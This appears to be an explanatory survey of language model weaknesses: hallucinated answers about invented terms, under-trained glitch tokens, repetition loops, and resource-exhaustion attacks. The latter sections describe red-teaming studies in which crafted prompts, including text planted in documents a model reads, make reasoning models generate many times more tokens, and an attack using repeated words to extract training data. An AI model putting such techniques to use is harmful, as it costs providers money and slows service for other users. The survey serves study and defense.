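GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, almost never accepted an invented term when asked whether it existed. Yet at low reasoning effort it named a place for 73% of them. The model could evidently recognize many of the terms as doubtful, but didn't when the question assumed they were real. A user who has misremembered the name of a disease will usually ask what it is or how to treat it, not whether it exists.

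GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, which generates text to work through a problem before answering. Jung and Gonen report that AbstentionBench, a 2025 test covering many kinds of unanswerable question, found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, even though the extra work might be expected to expose a false premise. One plausible explanation is that this training uses problems that have answers and rewards models for finding them.

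The length of the reasoning does not seem to be the cause. GPT-OSS invented less at medium effort than at low effort, although this comparison excludes replies that hit the length limit before reaching an answer, as many did at medium effort. The reasoning models in PhantomBench differed from the other models in more than their reasoning, so their high rates are weaker evidence than a comparison of the same model before and after reasoning training.

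Model size did not have the steady effect that Ivgi and colleagues saw in Pythia. When Jung and Gonen asked Alibaba's Qwen 3 models where invented events and other named things were located, the failure rate fell from 33% in the smallest model to 16% in one with 14 billion weights, then rose to 43% in one with 32 billion. Specialized training also had mixed results. The legal model SaulLM failed to abstain on invented legal terms 90% of the time, compared with 64% for a general model, while a medical version of Google's Gemma did much better than the original on medical terms.

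A low failure rate can also be misleading. The small Llama and Qwen models that abstained most on invented names also tended to decline more questions about common, real names. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstaining replies by hand and found false information in 11. In one of their examples, Mistral 7B said that a "Delta Air train crash" was not a widely known incident, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport and gave a date for it.

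Few people will ask about these invented names, but across models and question types, abstention on them correlated strongly with abstention on rare real names (0.78) and only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps chatbots abstain, because a search for an invented name finds nothing. A rare disease is harder because the search may return a few pages, which the model may misread.

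### Counting guesses

In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis published a test that penalizes guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its *hallucination rate* is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong, and abstains on the other 300. Its hallucination rate is 100 ÷ 400, or 25%, although only 10% of all its responses are wrong. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. Zhou and colleagues used almost the same ratio. A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so this model scores 60 − 10 = 50.

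In the first results, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. A program that always abstained would have had a net score of zero, beating every model except those three. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both figures). The rates for GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high, so these models guessed on at least about four in five of the questions they could not answer correctly.

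By late 2026 the results were much better. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have hallucination rates of 4%. This version of the test drops questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so easier questions cannot explain the improvement.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference between the two means that about 12% of its responses were wrong. Since it did not answer 21% of the questions correctly, its hallucination rate must be roughly 12 ÷ 21, or 57%, which is higher than the 48% of Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier. Fable scores well because it answers more questions correctly, but it still guesses on more than half of the rest.

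LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. A model that knows very little can reach such a rate by abstaining on most questions. For example, a model that gets 50 of 1,000 questions right and 76 wrong, and abstains on the other 874, has a hallucination rate of 76 ÷ 950, or 8%, but its net score is −2.6 and most of its answers are wrong. Anyone comparing hallucination rates therefore needs to look at accuracy as well.

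Gemini 4 is not an extreme case of this kind, but its caution probably means it answers fewer questions correctly. Fable, at different settings, takes the top three places for net score, and the lowest of those scores is 64, so a Gemini 4 model with a 4% hallucination rate must have answered no more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. If it got 60% right, it got only 1.6% wrong and withheld or left incomplete the other 38%. Fable would then be the better choice unless a wrong answer did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

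The trend toward confident error that Zhou and colleagues described has reversed in Google's strongest models, at least on short factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini showed a smaller reversal in 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 makes relatively few errors because it answers more questions correctly, not because it abstains more. Many smaller and open models still invent answers freely. Google's improvement has not been steady either, as Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on seven of eight measures in PhantomBench.

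Fable gave wrong answers to roughly one in eight of the questions it tried to answer. These questions were deliberately hard, so errors should be rarer in everyday use, which gives people less reason to look for them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people may stop checking facts altogether if AI becomes accurate often enough.

### Answers that used to be true

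Declining to answer can prevent an error only if something marks the answer as doubtful. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested questions for which there is often no such warning. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to the rules on voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

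Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some gave outdated information as if it were current, and several presented a rule that holds in one nation of the United Kingdom as if it held in all four.

A confidence threshold is a poor defense against such errors. A rule that was in force for years may appear thousands of times in the training text, and its replacement only a few times or not at all. Pretrained models are most reliable on facts that the text repeats often, so an outdated rule can be among the answers they are most confident in. Asking twice could produce the same outdated answer both times. It would catch only the less common cases, also found by Full Fact, in which a chatbot's answer changed from one day to the next.

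## Strings that derail text generation

A chatbot can fail at a trivial task because of the characters in the request. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat a word that means "population" in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. GPT-5 replied with a word in a different script that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The task required no knowledge, so GPT-5 was not guessing at an obscure fact.

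### Tokens a model hardly learned

The trouble starts with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Engineers usually build it before they train the model, using a smaller sample of text and a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. A string that one website repeats thousands of times can become a token this way. If the model's training data then leaves out that website, the token hardly ever appears during training.

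A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Training adjusts a token's embedding when that token appears in the training text. If a token never appears, its embedding stays roughly at its random starting values, or shrinks toward zero if training steadily reduces all weights. When a user later types that token's string, the rest of the network receives numbers it has not learned to interpret.

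Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these traces to find under-trained tokens automatically. They looked for embeddings close to zero in most models, but in models that use the same embeddings for reading and writing, they looked for embeddings similar to those of known unused tokens. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its vocabulary, and confirmed a token if the probability the model gave it never reached 1%. To check this shortcut, they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of the open model OLMo. This confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were in the most suspicious 2%.

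Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, though some models had more.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |

GPT-NeoX, Pythia and OLMo use essentially the same tokenizer. GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the dataset used to build it, while OLMo was trained on other data and has over ten times as many under-trained tokens. This is good evidence that a mismatch between the tokenizer's dataset and the model's training data is a main cause of under-trained tokens.

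A single file can create a bad token. Land and Bartolo traced several in StarCoder2, a model for programming code, to one document that repeats a misspelled placeholder text. In *From Where Words Come* (2026), Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov changed byte-pair encoding to skip or demote pairs that occur in few code projects. This substantially reduced the number of under-trained tokens, but they tested it only on models with 100 million weights. *MUTANT* (2025) reports a similar improvement in one-billion-weight models from filling the last tenth of the vocabulary with multi-word phrases instead of increasingly rare word fragments.

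Replacing a tokenizer gets rid of its bad tokens but can introduce others. Land and Bartolo found strings that confused Anthropic's Claude 2.1 but had no effect on Claude 3, which apparently has a new tokenizer. OpenAI introduced a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 773 Chinese tokens in it from gambling sites, pornography and other junk. GPT-4.1, which uses this vocabulary, could repeat 97% of ordinary Chinese tokens but only 52% of the junk ones. The older GPT-4 Turbo repeated all of them. Its vocabulary has no single tokens for the junk phrases, so the model reads each phrase as several familiar pieces.

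GPT-5 inherited the vocabulary, which Finke could examine because OpenAI had released the weights of gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, that model's tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o. About 936 tokens in gpt-oss had embeddings near the bottom of the size range, but almost all of these were reserved tokens or bytes that rarely or never occur in ordinary text. Many of the junk phrases had unusually large embeddings, so a search for small ones would miss them. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) calls under-trained tokens "silent failures" and says developers seldom identify them.

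*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) tested every token in ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of tokens failed at least one test. These rates don't show that the problem has grown since 2024, because a model can know a token well and still miscount its letters. But some failures matter to users. When someone asked a model about an icon library for websites, it described a game about building forts. Adding a space to the library's name changed the tokens, and the model then described the library.

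One remedy for faulty tokens is a table of substitutes. For each faulty token, a program searches offline for a sequence of other tokens that spells the same text and that the model handles well. When the faulty token appears in a request, the software swaps in the sequence before passing the request to the model. This reduced the average failure rate from 14.9% to 2.3% without changing any weights or ordinary tokens. Engineers have to rebuild the table whenever they change the model.

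Tang and colleagues write that the problem of under-trained tokens persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the reports they cite for those two models describe a repetition loop and a prompt that looked unfinished. The firm evidence for under-trained tokens in 2026 therefore comes from open models.

### Misspellings and unusual characters

Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments of ordinary words in the vocabulary. To build "include" and "including", it may first create "includ". Once the longer tokens exist, the fragment almost never appears by itself, so the model rarely trains on it. A typo or odd punctuation can still make it appear in the input. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) classified 4% to 10% of the English tokens in six widely used tokenizers as leftovers of this kind.

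They identified leftover tokens partly by comparing how often a token remains in the final tokenized text with how often it forms during tokenization. If a fragment forms 1,000 times and 990 of those merge into longer tokens, the ratio is 0.01, far below their cut-offs. They also required the token's neighbors to be predictable, which spares useful pieces such as the prefix "re". Their program splits the leftovers and recombines the pieces into better tokens, so "democr" + "atically" becomes "democratic" + "ally". Existing models could use the cleaned tokenizer without further training, and they became more robust to misspelled text.

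A typo can replace one familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. Tang and colleagues measured the effect of such splits separately from the effect of wrong letters while trying a simpler repair that didn't work. They deleted the merge rules that produce faulty tokens, which also changed how the tokenizer split many correctly spelled words. As a result, 9.7% of previously sound tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 6.5% in Qwen3.8 27B began to fail a test. These figures include many words that kept their usual tokens, so the rate for words that were split differently must be higher.

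Across the whole vocabulary, the share of new failures rose gradually as the researchers deleted more rules, but performance on a single word can drop abruptly. Qwen handled "Infrastructure" correctly as one token but failed when the same letters were split into three tokens. A model's average score on misspelled text can therefore fall slowly even when a single typo is enough to ruin an answer.

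Tang and colleagues replaced faulty tokens with single characters or bytes, but this repaired only 48% to 54% of them in three models. They tested isolated words, and a full sentence may give a model enough context to recover the meaning.

Unusual characters cause a related problem because tokenizers store many of them as sequences of bytes, some of which the model has hardly seen. Even common characters can be affected if engineers clean the training text differently from users' text. Land and Bartolo found that GPT-2 appeared not to have been trained on the tab character. StarCoder2 has no token for one byte, so its tokenizer substitutes the token that marks the end of a text. A character in GPT-4o's vocabulary also seemed to make that model produce an end-of-text token.

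### The token that ends a reply

A language model learns from its training examples where to place the end-of-text token or a similar token that ends its turn. If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the end token's probability stays at 2%, the reply will run for 50 more tokens on average. At 0.01%, it will run for 10,000.

Generation is more likely to continue too long when the software always picks the most probable token. If the end token has a probability of 30% at every step and some other token has 40%, the software never picks the end token. The model keeps generating text until it reaches a length limit, and the extra text costs money.

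A model usually stops when writing ordinary text because the context changes as it writes, and eventually the end token becomes the most probable. In a loop, the context changes little from one round to the next, so a model that did not stop after the third copy of a paragraph is unlikely to stop after the fourth. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *unbounded drift* for generation that has strayed from its task or no longer stops normally, as in a repeating loop.

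### How a repeated phrase feeds itself

Repetition is partly a side effect of language models' useful ability to continue patterns. The models use *attention* to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a component called an attention head gives the tokens so far weights that add up to one, then takes a weighted average of their information. Some heads, known as *induction heads*, specialize in continuing patterns.

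*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes how induction heads repeat earlier text. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada" again. An early attention head has already marked "Lovelace" as following "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head attends to the marked token and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. This helps a model use names that weren't in its training data, but it also makes any phrase in the text more likely to appear again.

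*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating a three-word sentence in a prompt raised the probability of its last word from 0.03 to almost 1. For longer phrases, even small increases in an already high token probability matter a great deal. If each token in a ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.9, the chance of another complete copy is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At 0.99 it is 90%, and at 0.999 it is 99%. Each copy makes the next more likely. The end token becomes less likely, because the model is copying a pattern in which each phrase was followed by more text.

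*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that sentences with a higher initial probability reinforce themselves more. Always choosing the most probable token tends to produce such sentences, which helps explain why this setting causes so many loops. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) found that, in models that listen and talk at the same time, the word the model ended up repeating had already become more frequent before the loop began.

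Researchers disagree about why models repeat themselves. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), some blame repetition in the training text, and others blame copying circuits in the trained network. Experiments support both explanations. Models trained on more repetitive text repeat themselves more. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), switching off the top 3% of induction heads, which copy earlier text, sharply reduced repetitive output, although switching off more brought some of it back. The two explanations are compatible, because training text affects which circuits form. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that units other than induction heads also take part, but only in models with two to three billion weights.

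### Reasoning models that go in circles

Instruction-tuned models had largely stopped looping, but the problem returned when developers began training models to reason at length. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. When the software always chose the most probable token, a model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of its responses, and a related model with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on the output of a larger model, looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones.

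Pipis and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak student spreading probability over steps it can't tell apart. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The student learns to restate the fact but can't tell which of five possible steps is correct, so it splits the 70% evenly among them, 14% each. Restating the fact, at 30%, becomes the most probable choice. The student restates it, returns to nearly the same position, and restates it again, much as small Pythia models repeated themselves when they ran out of facts.

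As with older models, the usual remedy is to add randomness by raising a setting called the *temperature*. This removed most of the loops, but OpenThinker3's answers remained much longer than its teacher's because it still hadn't learned which step to take. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap and suggest better training instead. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found a possible warning sign, a sudden shift of attention toward reflective phrases just before some loops begin.

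### When a long run of one word breaks attention

Users can also derail some models by asking them to repeat one word many times. The models eventually switch to unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this to the special role of the first token.

An attention head's weights must add up to one even when no token is useful to it. Models learn to put the spare attention on the first token, which researchers call an *attention sink*. The first attention layer marks that token, and a neuron in a later layer detects the mark and greatly increases the token's internal values. Those large values attract attention in the layers that follow.

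A long run of one word makes the marking step fail. The average of 500 identical items equals any one of them, and in these models a token's position affects only the weights, not the information being averaged. Any text before the run still counts, but five other tokens before 500 copies contribute only about 1% if all the tokens have equal weight. The layer's output for the last copy is therefore almost the same as if that copy came first. The model marks it and many of the other copies as the first token, and they draw attention away from the rest of the text.

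Yona and colleagues proved that as a run of one repeated token grows, the last copy becomes indistinguishable from a lone token, and they saw the same tendency within 500 copies in Llama 2. They designed a correction to the mechanism that largely prevented the problem without harming the model's other abilities. Their evidence comes from Llama and Mistral models, so it may not apply to newer designs. In 2023, researchers used repeated text to make ChatGPT emit passages of its training data, and OpenAI then patched the fault.

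### Loops and unfinished documents in 2026

Users still report loops in some of the strongest models. In the forum post *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of the programming tool Cursor describes Claude Opus 4.6 writing "are" about a thousand times while reasoning. According to one reply, this is a known issue that had also affected DeepSeek and Codex models. Tang and colleagues cite a bug report of an endless loop in GPT-6.

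The software around the model may sometimes be at fault. In *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, one contributor blamed a required output format, which restricts the tokens a model can choose. *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop* reports that the model filled its entire 256,000-token context with one punctuation mark, but this was on a hosting service within an hour of the model's release. Such reports show that loops still happen, but not how often.

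Claude Opus 5 had a different fault in July 2026. *I sent Claude Opus 5*, a post on the personal blog Austin's Nerdy Things, describes about 1,370 test requests, many containing only a formatting mark used to divide or head sections of a document. The model often answered these with an essay or a story, as if it had to continue a file, instead of asking what the user wanted. Ten identical requests produced replies from 17 to 4,867 tokens long, all of which ended normally. Opus 5 handled ordinary prose that broke off mid-word much better, pointing out the problem in all 12 attempts.

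A model can sometimes get out of a loop without outside help. In one run, the model drafted a suitable short reply, then filled line after line with words such as "Done." and "Final." Eventually it wrote that it was stuck in a loop and gave the reply it had drafted about 4,000 characters earlier.

The main fault disappeared when instructions in the request said that the model was chatting with a user, and it wrote no documents in 24 attempts. When told only that it was a helpful assistant, it still wrote documents in 9 of 12 attempts. Commenters on *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post about the same weakness, reported that the problem seemed to be gone from Anthropic's chat service but still affected developers who sent requests directly to the model.

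## Requests that exhaust computing resources

Every token a model writes takes computing time, and Claude Opus 5's replies to identical requests differed almost 300-fold in length. Longer replies cost more money and may delay other people using the same machine. An odd input can therefore do harm even if the reply is correct and ends normally.

### What one request costs

A language model reads the prompt in a single pass, processing the tokens in parallel. It then writes the reply, which takes another pass through the network for every token. Writing 1,000 tokens takes much longer than reading 1,000, because the model can't start on a token until it has the one before.

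In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the provider's cost for a request as

cost ≈ κ × (prompt tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens),

where κ is the average cost of processing one token. On hard problems the reasoning tokens can far outnumber the rest, even if the user sees only a short answer. The estimate is rough because κ isn't really constant. Attention relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so tokens become more expensive as the text gets longer.

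To avoid repeating work, the software stores some results for every token in the prompt and the reply. In each layer, attention uses a *key*, which determines how relevant a token is to later ones, and a *value*, which carries the token's information. The store of keys and values is called the KV cache. The number of bytes it needs per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number.

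Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights stores a key and a value for each token in each of its 80 layers. Every layer has 8 key-value heads of size 128, and each number usually takes up 2 bytes. One token therefore needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes of memory, or 320 KiB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A text of 32,000 tokens needs about 10 GB.

The cache normally has to stay in memory until the reply is finished, so a long reply uses more memory and also uses it for longer. If we ignore the prompt, a reply of *n* tokens occupies 1 token's worth of memory at the first step, 2 at the second and so on, which adds up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 over all the steps. This total is about 500,000 for a reply of 1,000 tokens and 50 million for one of 10,000, so a reply ten times as long has a total about a hundred times as large.

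### How long replies slow other users

Providers run many requests on the same machine at once. At each step the software adds one token to every reply in progress, so it reads the model's weights from memory only once for all of them. But it must read each request's cache separately.

Suppose a machine that can read 8,000 GB of memory per second runs this Llama model, whose weights take up 140 GB. It is working on 100 requests of 1,000 tokens each, whose caches total 33 GB. If only memory reads take time, each step lasts 173 ÷ 8,000 seconds, or about 22 milliseconds, and every user gets 46 tokens per second. If one of the requests grows to 32,000 tokens, every user's speed falls to 44 tokens per second. If ten of them do, it falls to 29.

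Up to this point the service degrades gradually, but memory can also run out. A machine with 160 GB left for caches has room for about 490 requests of 1,000 tokens or 15 of 32,000. Once the memory is full, new requests have to wait, or the software has to drop some caches and rebuild them later. A person who asked a one-line question then sees an empty screen and can't tell that someone else's request is the cause.

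In security research, *denial of service* means making a service slow, unavailable or too costly by using up its resources. A familiar example is flooding a website with requests. Fewer requests might have a similar effect on a language model if each one takes a lot of computation.

### From sponge examples to overthinking

In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced *sponge examples*, inputs that make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that sponge examples increased the energy use and delay of real translation services by up to 6,000 times.

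An ordinary image classifier does much the same calculations for every picture, so an attacker has little room to increase its work. Some classifiers save work by answering from an early layer when a picture is easy, and Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which altered pictures pushed such networks onto the path that requires the most computation. The number of layers still limits that computation. Systems that generate text have no such natural limit. In later work on translation, small changes to a sentence delayed the token that ends the output, so the output could run toward the maximum length. Other researchers showed that inputs requiring heavy computation can drain the batteries of small devices.

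Zhang and colleagues divide excessive generation by language models into unbounded drift, such as the repeating loops described earlier, and *overthinking*. When a model overthinks, the text stays on the task and ends normally, but it is far longer than the task needs. For example, a reasoning model asked for 2 + 3 may produce many redundant checks before it answers 5. If a reply begins as overthinking and turns into drift, Zhang and colleagues classify it by whatever mainly keeps the text going.

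Anyone trying to stop this waste can easily recognize a loop because the text repeats. Overthinking is harder to recognize because it looks like careful work on a hard problem, and sometimes only someone who knows how easy the problem is can tell that the work is unnecessary.

### How much longer the outputs became

In 2025 and 2026 several groups measured how much crafted inputs could lengthen a model's output. They used different models, tests and measures, so their headline figures are hard to compare. The table below converts their results to *amplification*, the computation a request uses divided by the computation a comparable ordinary request uses, with output tokens as a proxy for computation.

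In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models 1,000 times each, with and without crafted text in the prompt. They prepared this text using only replies from Llama 2 7B, then reused it on the other three models. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) had access to the weights of three open reasoning models and also tested larger models through the providers' online services. Wang and colleagues tested four large reasoning models, all through online services. The figures from the last two studies are for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

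| Study | Model | Access while preparing the inputs | Average output, ordinary | Average output, crafted | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Queries | 1,477 | 8,342 | 5.6 |
| | Llama 2 13B Chat | None | 369 | 2,055 | 5.6 |
| | Phi-3 mini | None | 2,687 | 11,061 | 4.1 |
| | Pythia 6.9B | None | 1,671 | 3,113 | 1.9 |
| Miao and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | Weights | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 |
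| | gpt-oss-20b | Weights | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 |
| | QwQ-32B | Weights | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Queries | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 |
| | OpenAI o3 | None | 363 | 798 | 2.2 |
| | DeepSeek-R1, full size | None | 854 | 1,060 | 1.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, full size | Queries | 343 | 4,121 | 12.0 |
| | Qwen3-Thinking | Queries | 765 | 4,082 | 5.3 |
| | OpenAI o3 | Queries | 367 | 1,405 | 3.8 |
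| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Queries | 530 | 987 | 1.9 |

Every model wrote more, but the amplification ranged from 1.2 to 31.5. The largest figure comes from a small model answering easy questions, where its ordinary replies averaged 424 tokens. Miao and colleagues cut off every reply at 16,384 tokens, so the most they could have measured for this model on those questions was 16,384 ÷ 424, or about 39. On harder problems, its ordinary replies averaged 1,271 tokens and the amplification was only 7.5. Its replies to the crafted requests were also somewhat shorter there, but most of the difference comes from the longer ordinary replies, so an attack looks more powerful when it is tested on easy questions.

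The same thing happened with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model. The amplification was 11.9 on grade-school problems, but between 2.6 and 3.2 on three difficult tests that included programming tasks and professional work. The difficult tests still added more tokens. The crafted version of the programming test added more than 9,000 per request, compared with about 2,600 for the grade-school problems. The number of added tokens is therefore a better guide to a provider's costs than the ratio.

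Results also depended on whether researchers had access to the target model. Inputs that Miao and colleagues prepared on a small model barely affected the full-size DeepSeek-R1, while Wang and colleagues, who queried the large model itself, got an amplification of 12.0. The gap was smaller for o3. A weak result with inputs prepared on another model is therefore poor evidence that a model is robust.

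Wang and colleagues' headline figure of 26.1 compares the longest crafted reply with the longest ordinary one for DeepSeek-R1 on competition math problems. Comparing average lengths on that test gives a similar ratio, 24.8, but the figures for ordinary replies are less reliable. For a test of simple arithmetic called SVAMP, the same paper gives DeepSeek-R1's average ordinary reply as 202 tokens in one place and 685 in another. The crafted replies averaged 3,589 tokens, so they were either 17.8 or 5.2 times as long. Each crafted average also seems to rest on only about ten questions. These results are good evidence that the effect exists in large commercial models, but only weak evidence of its exact size.

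Many of the long outputs in the study by Manu and colleagues came from letting the models run much further than a normal service would. Three of the four models were built to handle 4,096 tokens at a time, but the researchers let them write up to 16,384. Phi-3 reached that limit in 46% of runs with crafted text, compared with 2.3% without it, while the chat version of Llama 2 never reached it. The researchers note that they did not test large models, long-context models or commercial safeguards.

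In the same study, three small models wrote about twice as much on average in reply to prompts of three to seven random words as they did in reply to ordinary instructions. For DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model with seven billion weights, random words lengthened the output as much as crafted ones did. At least with small models, people who mean no harm can therefore use a lot of computing resources by sending a prompt that makes no sense.

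Liu and colleagues tested short prompts that read like natural questions on ten models, including commercial ones from the Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 generations. The models produced 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as for ordinary requests. The paper also reports a ratio of 286.7, which is the output length divided by the prompt length. An ordinary 10-token question with a 500-token answer has a ratio of 50, so this figure doesn't show how much the prompts increased the output.

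### Questions with a missing premise

People often ask questions that leave out necessary information, such as "Muffins cost $3 each. How much did Tom spend?" The best reply is one sentence asking how many muffins Tom bought. A model that looks for a way to calculate the total can generate thousands of tokens, because no such way exists.

Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fan and colleagues, which found that reasoning models tend to reason redundantly about questions that lack a premise instead of declining to answer. Wang's team used questions from that study as a comparison for their own crafted ones. The table shows how many times longer the average reply became when a premise was missing.

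| Model | Simple arithmetic (SVAMP) | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 343 tokens in reply to a complete grade-school problem, 3,093 when a premise was missing, and 4,121 when the question was designed to make it write a long reply. A missing premise, which a user might leave out by mistake, thus led to three-quarters as much output as a deliberate attack. In 7 of the 12 combinations of model and test, replies to questions with a missing premise were more than half as long as replies to the attack questions.

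This waste is hard to treat purely as a security problem because it can occur without hostile users. If 2% of the questions sent to DeepSeek-R1 lacked a premise, and each produced nine times the usual output, total output would rise by 0.02 × 8, or 16%. The people who asked those questions would wait longer, might pay for the extra tokens, and could still get an invented number.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote slightly less than usual on two of the three tests. The length of a reply doesn't show whether the model asked about the missing number or assumed one and carried on. On competition problems, it overthought roughly as much as o3.

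A likely cause is training on problems that have answers, the same cause suggested earlier for reasoning models' poor abstention. This training gives a model plenty of practice at trying another approach, but little at concluding that no approach will work.

### From longer answers to an outage

A reply ten times as long is a nuisance, but it doesn't bring down a service. To measure the effect on other users, Miao and colleagues ran the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model on a server with one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs these models. They sent it a request every two to four seconds for 50 minutes. When 10% of the requests were hostile, the average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and the speed fell from 79 tokens per second to 60.

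The wait for the first token of a reply also rose, but only from 22 milliseconds to 40, which nobody would notice. The caches filled 17% of the available memory. The server became severely congested only when the researchers raised the share of hostile requests further, in some runs to 100%. They describe this as a realistic demonstration of the danger. It does show the mechanism at work, but the slowdown was moderate when 10% of requests were hostile.

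The attack could do more or less damage to a commercial service than it did in the experiment. A commercial machine handles far more than 20 requests per minute, so it has less spare capacity to absorb the long ones. But a large provider can spread requests over many machines, and an attacker would need a great many requests to make up 10% of its traffic.

Liu and colleagues simulated a busier service, with replies of up to about 32,000 tokens. Hostile requests made up 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time, and the service completed roughly half as many ordinary requests as before. If a share *h* of requests is hostile and each takes *r* times as long as an ordinary one, their share of the computing time is

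*hr* / (*hr* + 1 − *h*).

With *h* = 0.1, a share of 64.3% corresponds to an *r* of about 16. If hostile requests took only 6.5 times as long, in line with the average token increase Liu and colleagues measured, their share would be 42%. If they took 16 times as long but made up only one request in a thousand, their share would be 1.6%. The share therefore depends heavily on how much of the traffic an attacker can supply.

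The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives one example of a public outage, which came from ordinary use rather than crafted prompts. When DeepSeek launched its R1 model in January 2025, a huge number of people tried it, and the company had underestimated how much computing the model's reasoning would need. The heavy traffic and long reasoning together used up DeepSeek's capacity and disrupted the service.

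The evidence on crafted prompts in these studies comes from test servers and simulations. An outsider would have difficulty tracing a real outage to such prompts, because only the provider can see the requests, and a prompt that causes overthinking can look like a hard question. A lack of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that such attacks don't happen.

Causing financial harm takes much less than causing an outage. Someone with a flat-rate subscription pays the same however long the model reasons, so the provider bears the extra cost. Customers who pay by the token bear it themselves, even if someone else wrote the text that caused it. Miao and colleagues point out that this text could come from a document the model reads, or from a dishonest company that passes requests on to the provider. When a model works in many steps, each step can add to the bill.

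### Defenses and their cost to honest users

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, calls this problem *unbounded consumption*. According to its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the problem occurs when an application lets users run a model excessively and without control, which can lead to denial of service, financial loss and theft of the model by copying its behavior. By this definition, the fault lies in the application around the model for failing to set limits.

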